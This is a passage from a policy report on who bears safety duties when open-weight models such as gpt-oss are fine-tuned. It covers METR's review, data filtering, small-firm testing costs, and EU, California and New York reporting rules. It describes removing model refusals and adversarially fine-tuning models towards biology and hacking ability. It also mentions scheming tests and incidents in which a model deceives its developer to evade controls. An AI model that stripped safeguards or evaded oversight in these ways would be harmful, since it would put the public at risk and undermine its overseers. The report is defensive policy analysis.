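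METR also describes the limits of its role. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says these conditions did not change its conclusions, though it removed a reference to the confidential draft.

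The review improved the experiment, but it was not an independent judgment on the release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group examined the results and concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

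### From "below our threshold" to "safe to release"

The argument for release has a gap that a little notation makes easier to see. Let *S* be the highest level of dangerous ability that the developer reached in its own tests, *G* the further gain that anyone else might achieve later, and *T* the level at which the model becomes too dangerous to release. OpenAI's test supports the claim that

*S* < *T*,

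but a release is safe in the long run only if

*S* + *G* < *T*.

A developer can measure *S* but has to estimate *G*. The safety buffer that Williams and colleagues propose allows for *G* in advance. OpenAI hasn't published such a buffer or *T* for biology, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much room was left.

The margin below High appears to have been small. By METR's count, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on errors in published laboratory procedures. It also fell short on the new test of unpublished procedures. The altered gpt-oss was close to o3 overall, so the conclusion that it stayed below High depended heavily on its poor laboratory troubleshooting. One reviewer suggested dropping the published-procedures test from the criteria because it represented real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no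 other test gave the same safety signal. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The tests also measure the danger only indirectly. Most consist of harmless questions about skills an attacker would need, since nobody can ethically test whether a novice can make a weapon. A model's score might therefore understate or overstate how much it would help an attacker in a real laboratory.

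### What later modifiers might add

OpenAI's researchers had better training software than nearly any attacker, which is a good reason to think *G* was small in August 2025. They also tried several other ways of raising the hacking model's scores, and none added more than four percentage points. But they could try only the methods they knew about at the time. OpenAI says its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, and Davidson and colleagues concluded much the same about pre-release tests in general. Modifiers can keep trying for as long as copies of the model exist, long after the developer's few weeks of testing.

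Modifiers may also have more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined, and they need not be malicious. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own research and then releases the new weights. Someone else could then adapt those weights with little further work. OpenAI did not ask METR to assess such risks, and METR notes that the start-up would fall outside the study's assumptions about attackers. The omission matters because an honest company with expert staff and good data could improve the model's ability in biology more than most criminals could.

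OpenAI tested the model with tools, which many developers neglect to do, but the tools were basic. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that specialised software, or a system that divides a job between several copies of a model, might have raised the scores. They also did no more of the broad training that first built the model, which might have added knowledge that fine-tuning could not.

OpenAI correctly assumed that people would remove gpt-oss's safeguards, and it based its release decision on what the model could do without refusals. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reports that hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since the release. So a developer can anticipate the most common dangerous modification, but it is harder to estimate how much more dangerous a rarer, more ambitious one would make the model.

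### The comparison with models already available

OpenAI's second reason for release was that similar models were already public. It compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models scored close to the altered gpt-oss, although OpenAI had not altered any of them in the same way.

That difference in treatment makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more cautious. If the researchers had also trained the other models towards harm, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have added less risk by comparison. But the comparison may also understate the absolute risk from models that anyone could already download.

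The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work. OpenAI then ran its own comparison and concluded that gpt-oss no longer stood out, although the model had not become any safer. If every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and the effect is similar to that of a chain of modifiers who each add a little danger.

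Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or beyond without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk. A legal duty should also consider both, because otherwise a developer could meet it by showing that its model adds little risk beyond what its least careful competitor has already released.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start

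A developer worried about *G* can try to make its model harder to improve in dangerous directions. Most attempts add safeguards after the main training, but modifiers can usually undo these within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI and British institute study mentioned earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed material before training began, so the model never learned it.

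Their filter worked in two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list associated with biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The second stage used a small language model to select which of the rest to exclude. This took less than 1% of the computation used in training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the main training data.

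O'Brien and colleagues trained models on the filtered and unfiltered data, then tried to teach them the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted attacks that used up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The original training used 550 billion tokens, so the largest attack was about 1,800 times smaller. At the prices assumed earlier for the EU rule, it would have cost about $12 in computation:

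6 × (6.9×10^9) × (3×10^8) ≈ 1.2×10^19 operations.

Good text on a specialised subject may be harder to get than computing power, so the task may be harder than the price alone would indicate. Still, O'Brien and colleagues have not shown that filtering would stop the attacker OpenAI imagined, who had millions of dollars to spend.

Adding a second kind of safeguard after training helped stop the filtered models from using dangerous information supplied in a prompt, but none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Their evidence also comes from small models that they did not train to hold conversations, and from a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological threats.

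OpenAI's experience was less encouraging. The company had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full amount. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology.

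The two studies are compatible. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a subject almost completely. OpenAI's comparison is also rough, because its two models may have differed in other ways. Filtering seems most promising for dangers that depend on specific facts. It is likely to help less against hacking, because the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss there were general.

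*Deep Ignorance* shows that an original developer can make some changes harder for modifiers, as well as forecast what they will do. Only the organisation that does the original training can use this approach. Such work is still at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* sets out 16 unsolved technical problems and finds little research on safety tools designed for open models.

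### A similar test in 2026

At least one other developer has followed OpenAI's example. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company did not count refusals as a lasting safeguard, because anyone can remove them. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on weapons and hacking. The paper reports that these versions gave no new help with such tasks and remained comparable to other open models.

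Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its work. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested for harm to vulnerable users. Thinking Machines says that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models. It also says that, in the tests where safeguards were relevant, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of Inkling's rivals.

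Thinking Machines' test, as the company describes it, is weaker than OpenAI's. The company removed the models' refusals but does not report training them to be better at biology or hacking. It gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close the altered models came to a dangerous level, and the outside findings appear only in its summary. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in open release because it sells a service for fine-tuning models.

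Thinking Machines' reasoning is better than that of Wallace and colleagues in one respect. It says that matching existing models is not enough to justify a release, and that it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues measured marginal risk only by test scores and listed this as a limitation. A model that is no more capable than its rivals may still be more dangerous if it is cheaper to run or easier to alter.

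Other developers may have done similar work, but Paskov and colleagues' survey of open models suggests that it is far from standard. Safety evaluations before release, like those Z.AI reports for GLM-5.3, cover the risks of later modification only if the developer tests altered versions of the model.

### What a duty to anticipate could require

These two cases show that an original developer can test likely modifications before release and still release the model. The American institute's draft recommends fine-tuning during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that auditors who can only send a model questions cannot assess the risk of modification. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point calls for developers to test, before open release, how well a model resists having its safeguards removed. OpenAI's experience suggests that models will usually resist poorly,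 so measuring what a model can do without its safeguards is more useful.

A reasonable duty would therefore start with testing a version of the model that no longer refuses requests. This test costs little, and if the result is far below the danger level, a small developer could fairly stop there. A developer whose model comes closer should also test it after training it towards the dangerous ability and giving it the tools that modifiers are likely to add. The developer should record what kind of attacker it assumed, how much margin it left for later gains and what result would have stopped the release.

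That last item matters because both published tests ended in a decision to release, so they don't show what either company would have done after a bad result. The Centre for Future Generations points out that developers decide on open releases by their own judgement, with no shared standards. Fixing a threshold before the test would at least prevent a company from choosing one afterwards to suit its result. METR suggests that a developer unwilling to publish its thresholds could show them to outside reviewers before the evaluations begin.

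The developer does not have to publish everything. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the altered models private to avoid helping attackers. Reviewers can see the details in confidence, as METR did, but they should have more than 14 business days to influence the work and be free to publish their conclusions.

No test could guarantee that every future version will be safe. The California bill required reasonable care, and a documented test of this kind would have been good evidence of it if the developer took the results seriously. But a developer could meet a duty to rule out every dangerous modification only by keeping the weights private, and even then customers might misuse a fine-tuning service.

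The duty will also get harder to meet as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. An honest test would then show that the model is too dangerous without its refusals, and the developer would have to withhold the weights or find a safeguard that modifiers cannot remove.

Even a careful original developer could warn only that major retraining on biology might use up the safety margin. It could not know what data METR's biology start-up had or how well the retraining would work. The start-up would know both, and only it could test the new model before release.

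## What a small firm that fine-tunes a model can reasonably be asked to do

METR's biology start-up had expert staff and could afford major retraining. Most modifiers are poorer, so a more ordinary case better shows what the law can require of them. Suppose a firm of five people fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions that biologists follow at the bench. It publishes the new weights for anyone to download. The project is the same size as the fine-tune used earlier to work out the EU's threshold, so the computation for training costs about $42.

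The five people at the firm mean no harm and would like to know whether their fine-tuning has made the model more useful to someone trying to build a virus. They have perhaps a few thousand dollars and a few weeks to find out.

### What a full evaluation takes

The most direct test is to give novices some laboratory work, let half of them use the model, and count how many in each half succeed. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a threat simulation.

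*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. An ethics board approved it, experts in virology and national security advised on it, and two coordinators carried the samples so that the assessors would not know which group produced them.

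One of the organisers, writing for METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the trial took the dedicated attention of four people for over a year. A similar trial would occupy four of the hypothetical firm's five people.

Even this trial was too small. Only four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

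The firm would need more people still, because it wants to know how its version differs from an original that anyone can already download. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the original (*p*₁) and 10% with the derivative (*p*₂). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 430 people.

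That makes 860 participants, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

Tests on a computer are much cheaper, but their costs still rise quickly. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article by members of its community, lists prices for general tests of AI systems. One run of GAIA, a test of AI assistants, can cost $2,829. One run of PaperBench, which asks a system to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500. A single run is often unreliable, and eight runs cost eight times as much. According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by FAR.AI, thorough and timely evaluation of new AI capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

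The firm cannot buy some of what it needs to test its model. Test writers have good reasons to keep questions about dangerous biology private, since published questions can end up in training data and may give useful hints. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied partly on unpublished laboratory procedures and on help from SecureBio, and a five-person firm would have trouble getting either.

The firm would also have trouble interpreting a result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on computer tasks rather than laboratory work, and found that those with AI models outperformed both an internet-only group and experts. That study came out in the same month as the laboratory trial. If the firm's model did well on a written test, the firm would not know whether the model could help someone doing laboratory work.

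### Why a complete exemption is hard to defend

The laboratory trial gives some support to the view that the state should leave such a firm alone. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, and probably no more than 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because some hand skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, which more training on written protocols would not change.

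But the models in the trial are now more than a year old, and some of their failures were the kind that the firm's training might correct. They gave good instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer such errors after specialised training on genomic and protocol data. Poor troubleshooting of laboratory procedures was also the main reason the altered gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's danger level. A hundred million tokens may be too few to make much difference, but this is a guess, and somebody ought to check it before the weights are public.

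The training could also weaken the model's refusals, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does. Narrow training sometimes has stranger effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure computer code went on to behave badly when asked about unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The firm is training on laboratory protocols rather than insecure code, so its model may well be unaffected.

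If the firm's model were affected, the firm could easily miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the damage as broad but uneven, with some test questions revealing it much more than others. They also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less general damage, and found no strong example. However, the original model's internal activity on a test question helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would do on it. If that holds up, an original developer might be able to tell modifiers which questions to check.

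A firm with few staff can fine-tune a model that many people use. Exempting small firms would also give a larger company a reason to outsource its riskier fine-tuning to one.

### What the existing tests make of the firm

The firm's fine-tune is 50,000 times too small to make the firm a provider under the EU's rule of thumb. The original model is also below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so its developer probably has no duty to consider biological risks either.

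California's SB 53 would also cover neither company, because its threshold is 10^26 operations, far more than the two training runs combined. The vetoed SB 1047 would not have covered the original model, so it would not have treated the firm's version as a covered derivative. If regulation begins at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the test proposed by Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI stops at its first question, because the original model is unregulated.

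Now suppose that the original developer had used 25 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Its training compute would be

6 × (7×10^10) × (2.5×10^13) ≈ 1.05×10^25 operations,

just above the EU's line for systemic risk. The original developer would then have to assess that risk, arguably including foreseeable fine-tuning. The firm still would not. Nothing would change in California.

Under the Centre for the Governance of AI's test, the firm's duties would depend on what it knew. It did not set out to alter the safeguards, and it used about 1/24,000 of the computation suggested as a warning level. If it has run no tests, it has no scores showing that the model became better at risky tasks. The only remaining warning sign of the three suggested is an explicit warning from the original developer. Whether the same firm with the same dataset has duties could therefore depend on whether the developer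 of the model it chose had published such a warning.

The dataset seems a better clue than any of these. Anyone can see before training begins that laboratory protocols bear on biological risk. Separating the dangerous protocols from the harmless ones is harder, since people grow cells in much the same way for vaccines as for viruses.

### Five lighter duties

A regulator could ask for several measures short of a $1.9 million trial. The costs in the table are rough estimates for this firm.

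| Duty | What it would catch here | Cost to the firm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the original model's documentation | Users who assume that the old safety results still apply | A day or two of work | Any danger the firm has not noticed |
| Rerun a short safety test supplied by the original developer | A large loss of refusals or a large jump in biology scores | Under $1,000 and up to a week | Small changes, and faults the questions do not touch |
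| Stay within the limits of the original safety case | Training on a type of data the developer had warned about | An afternoon's reading, and perhaps some lost data | This project, if the limits cover only computation |
| Use an evaluation run by a hub or public body | Dangerous skills that take experts or private questions to find | Little money, but perhaps weeks of delay | Models the service has no time to test |
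| Take on fuller duties when a warning sign appears | This project, if biological data counts as a sign | Nothing at first, then possibly more than it can pay | Dangers that give no sign |

Documentation is the easiest request to justify. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could update the original developer's documents instead of writing its own. They also point to EU food law, under which a business must be able to say who supplied a product and who received it. A firm that publishes weights cannot list everyone who downloads them, but it can name the original model and describe the protocols. If someone later finds a problem with either, others can work out which models may be affected.

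The short safety test would give the firm the most information for its money. The firm would put the same questions to the original model and to its own, and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in the pharmaceutical industry, where a company that makes a generic drug has to show regulators that its product is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

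Such a test can be short. Hugging Face's article gives the example of a general-knowledge test that researchers cut from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. But that took careful selection of the questions, and an ordinary set of 100 is much less precise. For a model that gets about half the answers right, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10,

or ten percentage points either way. The safety buffer in the earlier example was only 15 points wide. Four hundred questions would bring the margin down to about five points, which is good enough to notice a large jump.

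Even if the firm's model refused all 330 of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, the firm could be 95% confident only that the model's failure rate on similar requests was below about 0.9% (3/330). Because safety scores are so unstable, the firm should also test the exact version it plans to publish and test again after any retraining, which at $42 a run is not the main expense.

The original developer would have to supply the test. It presumably has one already, so sharing most of it should be easy. The developer could keep the most sensitive questions private and run them itself on the firm's model, though the firm may not want to show an unreleased product to a possible competitor.

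Safety-case limits would help the firm only if the original developer had written them with biology in mind. A limit on computation would be useless, since $42 of training would fall within almost any such limit. If the limit covered virology methods, the firm could search its protocols for a list of worrying terms, much as O'Brien and colleagues did in the first stage of their filter, and remove what it found. On a dataset this small, the search would cost almost nothing. The main drawback is that the model would be less useful to vaccine researchers, who may be some of the firm's best customers.

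### Sharing the expensive tests

A hub or public body could do what the firm cannot. METR reports that most of the laboratory trial's costs were fixed and that it is fairly easy to give participants another model to use once they are there. AI companies could pool money for such trials, or safety institutes could run them. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise the work.

The firm should not expect such a trial to clear its own model. METR suggests running trials about twice a year, and only where a company could still tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is not possible once the weights are published. Regular trials would still help the firm by showing how well scores on cheap tests predict how much a model actually helps people in a laboratory. The firm could then run a cheap test and have some idea of what the score meant.

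The other difficulty is the number of derivatives. If Hugging Face spent $100 testing each new derivative of Alibaba's Qwen models, at about 200 a day, the bill would be $7.3 million a year for one family. Most of that money would go on models that hardly anyone uses. A hub could save money by choosing which models to test based on what their makers declare about the original model and the training data. This would work better than testing only popular models, which many people have already downloaded. The documentation duty would therefore make a testing service much cheaper, provided that people fill in the forms honestly.

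Hugging Face's article points out that companies, academics and auditors often pay to run the same tests on the same models, because nobody has published the detailed results in a reusable form. If the original developer released its model's answers to each test question, the firm could also save money by testing only its own version. A trusted body might have to hold the results of tests on dangerous biology.

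### What should happen after a warning

A duty that grows when a warning sign appears could ruin the firm if "fuller duties" meant the evaluations a large developer runs. The firm could instead remove the most sensitive protocols, sell access to the model while keeping the weights private, or wait to publish the model until someone with the right expertise has tested it. Each option has drawbacks, and selling access also means paying for computers and monitoring how customers use the model, but a firm of five people could still manage them.

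The duty would then be fairly simple to state. A modifier whose project shows a warning sign either gets its model tested or does not publish the weights. (Someone who wants a dangerous model will ignore this, as they would ignore all five duties.)

### Whether size should matter

The best argument for asking less of small firms is that the same cost weighs more heavily on them. The laboratory trial's $1.9 million cost comes to $380,000 for each of the firm's five people, but only $380 per person at a company with 5,000 staff. Williams and colleagues warn that burdens of this kind can leave a market to the largest companies. The Partnership on AI likewise accepts in its guidance that safety measures for a specific use can strain smaller organisations. Hugging Face's article also raises the concern that if only the largest AI companies can pay for reliable tests, the public will depend on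 them to judge their own models.

However, a dangerous model harms people just as much when its maker is small. Even a small generic drug company has to prove that its pills are equivalent to the original, and few patients would want it exempted.

Exempting small modifiers from safety duties could increase market concentration, as could imposing those duties. Legislators may then put the whole burden on original developers, who could respond by forbidding modification or keeping their weights private. Williams and colleagues expect that response to entrench the largest companies. The five-person firm has no business without an open model to modify, so it may be better off with a modest duty of its own than with a law that gives original developers a reason to stop releasing weights.

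Whether a model needs checking depends on how dangerous it might be, not on the size of the firm. But size is a good reason to change who does the checking and who pays. For most fine-tunes, a few lines of documentation and a short test would be enough, and a small firm can afford both. When the training data or test scores raise concerns, a public or pooled service should do the harder tests at a price that a firm of five can afford.

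Without a publicly funded testing service, a duty to have risky derivatives tested would add an expense for large companies but effectively ban small firms from producing them. A government that wants small firms to have these models tested should therefore fund the service before it imposes the duty.

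## Who must tell whom when a modified model becomes more dangerous

Suppose the five-person firm runs a short safety test before publishing its model and finds that training on laboratory protocols has made the model much better at answering virology questions. No AI law in the EU, California or New York would require the firm to tell anyone.

With this information, an authority could ask for more tests before the weights become public, and the original developer could check whether other fine-tunes have the same effect and warn the people making them. An outside researcher might discover the problem first, and would then have to work out whom to tell. Existing rules cover parts of this, but mostly for companies much larger than the firm.

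### Notifying the European Commission

The EU has the clearest rule on what a modifier must tell an authority. A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model, normally by using more than a third of the original training compute, must notify the Commission. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the notice "without delay" and within two weeks of the model meeting the relevant requirement or of it becoming known that the model will do so.

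For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens took about 1.5×10^25 operations, which makes it a systemic-risk model. Another company plans to train all its parameters on 10 trillion more tokens:

6 × (10^11) × (10^13) = 6×10^24 operations.

That is above one third of the original compute (5×10^24), so the company has to notify.

The European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large training run starts, since they have to plan the run and reserve the computers. If the same reasoning applies to modifiers, the two weeks would begin once a modifier had settled its plan, perhaps months before the modified model existed. A modifier that expected to stay below the compute threshold would have to track its compute during training in case it went over.

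The notice should give the amount of compute to two significant figures, here 6.0×10^24, and explain how the company estimated it, including any approximations. The Commission's list of what to include does not mention the model's capabilities. A company that trained the model on 10 trillion tokens of Portuguese newspapers would have to notify, while someone who spent a few dollars removing the original model's refusals normally would not.

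The Act itself ties the duty to notify less closely to compute. Article 52 applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page says that providers must notify when a model meets the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines say that only two compute thresholds currently trigger a notice: 10^25 operations in total, or the one-third threshold for someone modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

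The Commission could add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Even then, a benchmark of general ability might miss the firm's model, which could match the leading models in virology but trail them in everything else.

Capabilities do matter if a provider argues that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model. The Commission then wants actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly advises the provider to describe its training data and the tools it expects the model to use. The Commission may therefore learn most about a modified model's capabilities from a modifier who is trying to show that they are limited.

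If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A company that relied on poor benchmark scores would presumably have to report a later jump in those scores. This is the closest the EU procedure comes to a duty to report a gain in capability, but it applies only to companies that have already notified the Commission and had their argument accepted.

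### Designation and alerts from experts

According to the text of the Act in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission may designate a model as systemic-risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified it about. It can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria in an annex to the Act. This lets the Commission respond to danger that the compute thresholds miss.

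The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from its scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that the panel has 60 members, who serve two-year terms and advise on systemic risks, how to classify models, and other matters.

When a provider's duties begin depends on why the Commission designated its model. If the Commission relied on the criteria in the annex, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, the duties began when the model first met the condition, and the Commission may fine the provider. A provider whose model was designated under the annex can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

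Designation is hard to apply to derivatives because its duties fall on a model's provider, and a modifier below the one-third threshold is normally not a provider. If the original model posed no systemic risk and the derivative does, the Commission could say that the modification significantly changed the model, which is its underlying test for treating a modifier as the provider. If the original was already a systemic-risk model, designating the derivative would not settle who is responsible for it, because the Commission would still have to show that the modifier had significantly changed the risk.

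Someone also has to bring the derivative to the Commission's attention, since 60 part-time experts cannot watch every new model on Hugging Face. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, both with confidentiality measures. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) quotes a Commission official who said that the AI Office would also monitor concerns raised by national regulators and citizens. An employee of the firm or an outside researcher could therefore report the derivative, but neither would have a duty to do so.

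### Incident reports in California and New York

The American state laws require reports about incidents, usually after harm has happened. The table compares the rules in California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with those in New York's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act and takes effect in January 2027.

| Question | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report? | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
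| To whom? | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast? | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| What if people are in imminent danger? | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours |
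| What goes in the report? | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The same |
| What is the maximum penalty for a large developer that fails to report? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Must a modifier report? | Probably only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations | Probably only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |

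New York's deadline is shorter and harder to put off, because the reporting period can start before the company has formally decided that an incident occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure their staff can tell a technical bug from a reportable incident in time to meet the deadline.

Both states define a "critical safety incident" as any of the same four events. The first is unauthorised access to, or modification or removal of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

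A bad test result for a derivative fits none of these unless the test reveals that kind of deception. The reference to unauthorised modification doesn't cover changes permitted by the licence under which a developer published the weights, because the developer has authorised them. Even an unauthorised modification would count only if it led to death or injury.

If someone else's modified version of a frontier model caused a catastrophe, the original developer might still have to report it. The developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, which arguably include fine-tuned copies. New York's negotiators apparently anticipated this case. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes wording, agreed when the governor signed the original act, that would have let a developer describe the limits of its knowledge when reporting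 on a model modified by an "unaffiliated third party." The amending law omits this wording, but the new office could restore it through its power to add reporting rules.

The firm could report voluntarily, because both states must provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. But officials must review reports from frontier developers, and only "may" review those from the public. The form also includes a question about why the incident qualifies, and the firm could not honestly say that it does.

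Williams and colleagues suggest requiring some modifiers to report risks as well as incidents, which would cover the firm's test result. Combined with the registration they propose, this reporting would give an authority some idea of which modifiers to contact if a similar problem turned up elsewhere.

### Messages between modifiers and original developers

No law considered here requires a modifier to tell the original developer what it has found. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a way for people to contact them, so a modifier of a frontier model would know how to reach its developer, but neither state requires the developer to reply.

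Suppose a firm's modified model has stopped refusing dangerous requests, and the same thing happens when the firm trains the original model on harmless text. The fault probably affects many other modifiers, and the original developer is well placed to confirm it on its own copy. The firm may still keep quiet, since the developer could be a competitor or might start asking about licence terms. A fair duty to inform the developer would cover faults that seem likely to affect other derivatives, but would not require the firm to disclose details of its own product.

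The EU's documentation rule comes closest to requiring providers to warn modifiers, because a provider must document its model's capabilities and limitations and keep that information up to date throughout the model's life. A provider that learned how easily fine-tuning destroys one of its safeguards should arguably add that to the documentation. But a company that downloaded the model last year may never look at the new version. It might not receive any documentation anyway, because ordinary open models are exempt from the rule.

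An original developer that runs customers' fine-tuning on its own computers could pause a job that looked risky, explain the problem to the customer and suggest a safer dataset. Most customers would presumably be grateful. The developer might inform an authority only if the danger was severe or the customer carried on elsewhere, because automatically reporting confidential projects would drive honest customers away.

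When people can download a model's weights, the developer usually has no list of whom to warn. It can put a notice on the model's page, and a hosting service could send the notice to everyone who has named that model as the source of a derivative. This would take little effort, but it would miss anyone who never published their version.

### Flaws that affect a whole family of models

Software companies already use coordinated disclosure to handle problems found by outsiders. The finder tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinating body can pass the report to all of them.

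Longpre and colleagues propose a similar system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes in which developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it may affect. They propose this partly because jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, often work on several companies' models.

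Derivatives make the shared infrastructure more important. If one of the two fine-tunes behind most of IBM's Granite family had introduced a dangerous fault, IBM would not have caused it and could not have corrected it, so telling only IBM would not have been enough. A researcher would have needed to tell the fine-tune's maker and everyone further down that branch. Hugging Face's records of which model came from which would help identify them, where modifiers have filled those records in.

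The practice of publishing full details of a software bug after a fixed delay depends on users installing a repair. It makes less sense for a dangerous capability, because someone who wants the dangerous version of a model can keep it even after the model's maker publishes a safer one. Modifiers mostly need to know which versions to avoid, and they can learn that without seeing the questions that exposed the danger.

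### Has any modifier given notice?

As of October 2026, there is no publicly documented case of a modifier telling an authority or an original developer that its changes had made a model more dangerous. The most prominent AI incident of the summer was the attack on Hugging Face, which according to Soares involved an agent running on two OpenAI models, not a model modified by another company. Many modifiers do announce that they have removed a model's safeguards, but they do it to attract users, by putting "uncensored" in the model's name.

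The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has found anything worth reporting. Few modifications reach the EU's compute threshold, and modifiers below it have little reason to volunteer a bad result. Any reports that exist may be secret, since California exempts incident reports from its public records law. California will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, and New York's first is due a year later, but neither is likely to identify a derivative model.

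### Should a gain in dangerous capability trigger a duty to report?

The most direct way to fill the gap would be to require modifiers to report when a model becomes better at something dangerous, however little computing power they used. For example, a modifier might have to notify an authority if its version scored ten percentage points higher than the original on a virology test. This rule would cover the firm's discovery, but like the test that Williams and colleagues propose, it would give firms a reason not to check whether their models had become more dangerous.

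To see how strong that reason could be, let *t* be the cost of the test, *q* the chance that the result would require a report, and *R* what reporting would cost the firm in legal advice, delay and lost customers. A firm that tests can expect to pay

*t* + *qR*,

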